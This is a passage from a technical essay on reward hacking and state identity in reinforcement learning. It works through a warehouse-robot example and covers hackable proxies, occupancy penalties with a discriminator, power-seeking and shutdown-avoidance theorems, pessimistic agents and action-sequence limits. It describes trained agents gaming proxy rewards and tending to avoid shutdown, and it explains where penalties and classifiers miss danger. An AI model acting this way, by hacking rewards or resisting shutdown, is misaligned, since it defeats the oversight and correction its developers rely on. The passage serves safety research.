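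The proof assumes a finite number of states, and Skalse and colleagues leave more general environments to future work. The definition carries over to continuous states, with an integral in place of the sum. Splitting a cell leaves the return unchanged because the occupancies of its parts add up to the occupancy of the whole. An engineer can show that a proxy is hackable without counting visits, by running two policies and comparing their average returns under both rewards. Showing that no such pair exists would require considering every policy.

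Wrong merges can create hackable proxies. Suppose the proxy gives 1 point for each step in a cell that covers both the strip and some safe floor. The true reward gives the same point but subtracts 50 for each fall, after which a crew puts the robot back. The old policy spends 10 steps on the safe side and gets 10 points under both rewards. A new policy spends 12 steps in the strip, where the robot falls on one step in ten. It gets 12 proxy points, but its expected true reward is 12 × (1 − 50/10) = −48.

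*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a less strict definition that starts from an existing base policy. A proxy qualifies if it correlates with the true reward over the state-action pairs that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy earned. A proxy can therefore qualify even if it is badly wrong on pairs that the base policy rarely visits.

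A proxy can therefore correlate highly with the true reward and still omit a serious danger. Suppose the robot spends 0.1 per cent of its time in the strip, where falls cost an average of 5 points per step, and the proxy equals the true reward except that it ignores falls. If the proxy has a standard deviation of 1 and doesn't depend on whether the robot is in the strip, the correlation is still 0.99. A policy that spent 10 per cent of its time in the strip would lose 0.5 points per step, and the proxy would not show the loss.

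To prevent this, Laidlaw and colleagues penalise differences between the occupancies of the new policy and the base policy. Developers who train language models on human feedback usually penalise differences between the two policies' action probabilities, which can miss large changes. If the robot turns left instead of right at one junction and otherwise follows the base policy, its choices differ on one step in 1,000, but it may spend the other 999 steps in a different part of the warehouse.

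Their penalty is the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = (average of p/q over the new policy's steps) − 1,

where p and q are the occupancies of a state-action pair under the new policy and the base policy. Suppose the robot's time in the strip rises from 0.1 to 10 per cent. The ratio is 100 in the strip and about 0.9 elsewhere, so the average is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 10.8 and χ² is 9.8. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the same ratio, is only 0.37. The chi-squared penalty therefore reacts much more strongly when a policy moves into a place that the base policy rarely visited.

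Counting exact states can't provide these ratios, because a state in one log almost never occurs in the other. Laidlaw and colleagues train a classifier, the discriminator, to stand in for the counts. The principle is simple. The classifier receives equal numbers of steps from the two policies and estimates the probability D that a given step came from the new one. A perfect classifier would output D = p/(p + q), so

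p/q = D/(1 − D).

In the strip, D would be 0.1/(0.1 + 0.001) = 0.99, which gives the correct ratio of 100. Nobody has to choose a cell width, and an irrelevant split doesn't change the true ratio because it divides p and q by the same factor.

The classifier now determines which states count as the same. If its network can't distinguish the strip from the aisle, it gives both a D of 0.5, the ratio is 1, and the penalty disappears. A network that memorises individual images can separate every step of the new policy from those of the base policy, so even an exact copy of the base policy looks completely different. Testing the classifier on steps it did not train on reveals memorisation but not a failure to distinguish the strip from the aisle. Detecting that failure requires pairs of images that differ only in the danger. Rarely visited places are also hard to measure, because a sample of 1,000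 steps from the base policy contains only about one from the strip.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared occupancy penalties with action penalties on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar regulation and a language model trained on human feedback. They report that occupancy penalties led to more true reward in all four, while action penalties were difficult to tune in some. Their theory assumes finitely many states for simplicity, but they expect it to extend to infinitely many. Its main result is a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and the required penalty shrinks as the correlation between the proxy and true rewards grows.

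### States and events that were new after training

The strip is risky for a proxy because the base policy supplies so little data there. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) study the extreme case of states that the agent never visited during training. They divide a finite set of states into visited and unvisited. A goal is training-compatible if the agent's actions in the visited states are optimal for it.

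In the game *CoinRun*, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so reaching the coin and reaching the end were both goals compatible with the training. When the testers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then consider an agent that can either shut down or continue in a new situation. Training doesn't constrain the rewards of unvisited states, so a goal that is compatible with training remains so however those rewards are rearranged. If shutting down is best under a compatible goal, swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can revisit again and again makes continuing better, provided the agent values the future enough. With n suitable states to swap with, at least n times as many compatible goals favour continuing as favour shutting down. If training picks one of these goals at random, the agent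 will probably avoid shutdown.

This number depends on how the state space is divided into cells. With nine suitable states, among goals that favour one option over the other, at least 90 per cent favour continuing. Dividing each of those states into ten raises this minimum to 98.9 per cent, although the agent's situation is the same. With exact continuous states, n can drop to zero, because a moving robot may never return to the same point. The theorem is therefore better evidence for a general tendency than for any particular probability.

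Dividing states into visited and unvisited also stops being useful, because exact states almost never repeat, so nearly every later state counts as new. An engineer can instead count a state as visited if it lies in a visited region or shares certain features with past states, but then which situations count as new depends on the regions or features the engineer chooses.

Function approximation weakens the argument about rearranging rewards but doesn't remove the problem. A network can't easily represent a goal that changes arbitrarily from one pixel to the next, so training on some states also constrains its goal in nearby ones. But "go to the coin" and "go to the end of the level" are both simple goals for a network. The danger comes from features that always occurred together in training, because generalising between similar images doesn't separate them.

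Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, avoid dividing up states by working with events. An event is a set of possible histories, such as those in which a wheel has left the floor. An event can have happened before even if no exact state has recurred. Their idealised agent considers a set of models of the world and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across them. It can also defer to a mentor.

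"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" proves that, under an assumption about the models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids causing an unprecedented event with probability at least 1 − δ. Roughly, the agent's set of models includes one in which everything continues as before until a wheel leaves the floor, after which there is no more reward. Until a wheel leaves the floor, no observation can be evidence against this model, so the agent stays away from the edge. Over time, the probability that the agent defers to the mentor approaches zero, and its performance becomes at least as good as the mentor's.

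Events still need an identity rule. "The robot is at a position it has never occupied to the nearest nanometre" is also an event, and it happens on almost every step. An agent that had to avoid every such event could never move, so the guarantee can be useful only for a limited range of events. Replacing the ideal set of models with a few neural networks causes a different problem. If all five networks learned from the same log and predict that the stairs are as harmless as the floor, even the most pessimistic prediction does not show the danger.

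### Counting actions instead of states

A designer could also define safety over sequences of actions instead of states. The program can record exactly which commands it sent, so this approach needs no camera, embedding or estimate of hidden variables. Short sequences also repeat. With four actions there are 1,024 five-step sequences, so each appears in the robot's log about 98 times on average.

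The counts fall quickly as sequences get longer. There are about a million possible ten-step sequences, roughly ten for each step in the log. Steering angles and other continuous actions almost never repeat unless the designer rounds them, which again requires choosing cells.

The bigger problem with counting command sequences is that the same commands have different effects in different places. Driving forward for five steps is harmless in the middle of an aisle and disastrous 0.3 m from the stairs, yet both cases share a counter. Sequences also separate cases that should be counted together. On a grid, 184,756 shortest routes lead to a square ten steps to the right and ten steps up, and each would have its own counter even if the route made no difference to what happened next. For a language model, counting sequences instead of states gains nothing, because the prompt and the tokens written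 so far are already the state.

Action sequences are still useful for limits that should apply everywhere. For example, a controller can block a fourth consecutive command to accelerate, whatever the camera shows. But to prevent a fall, the limit would have to be strict enough for the most dangerous place in the warehouse, and the robot would have to drive everywhere as slowly as it does there.
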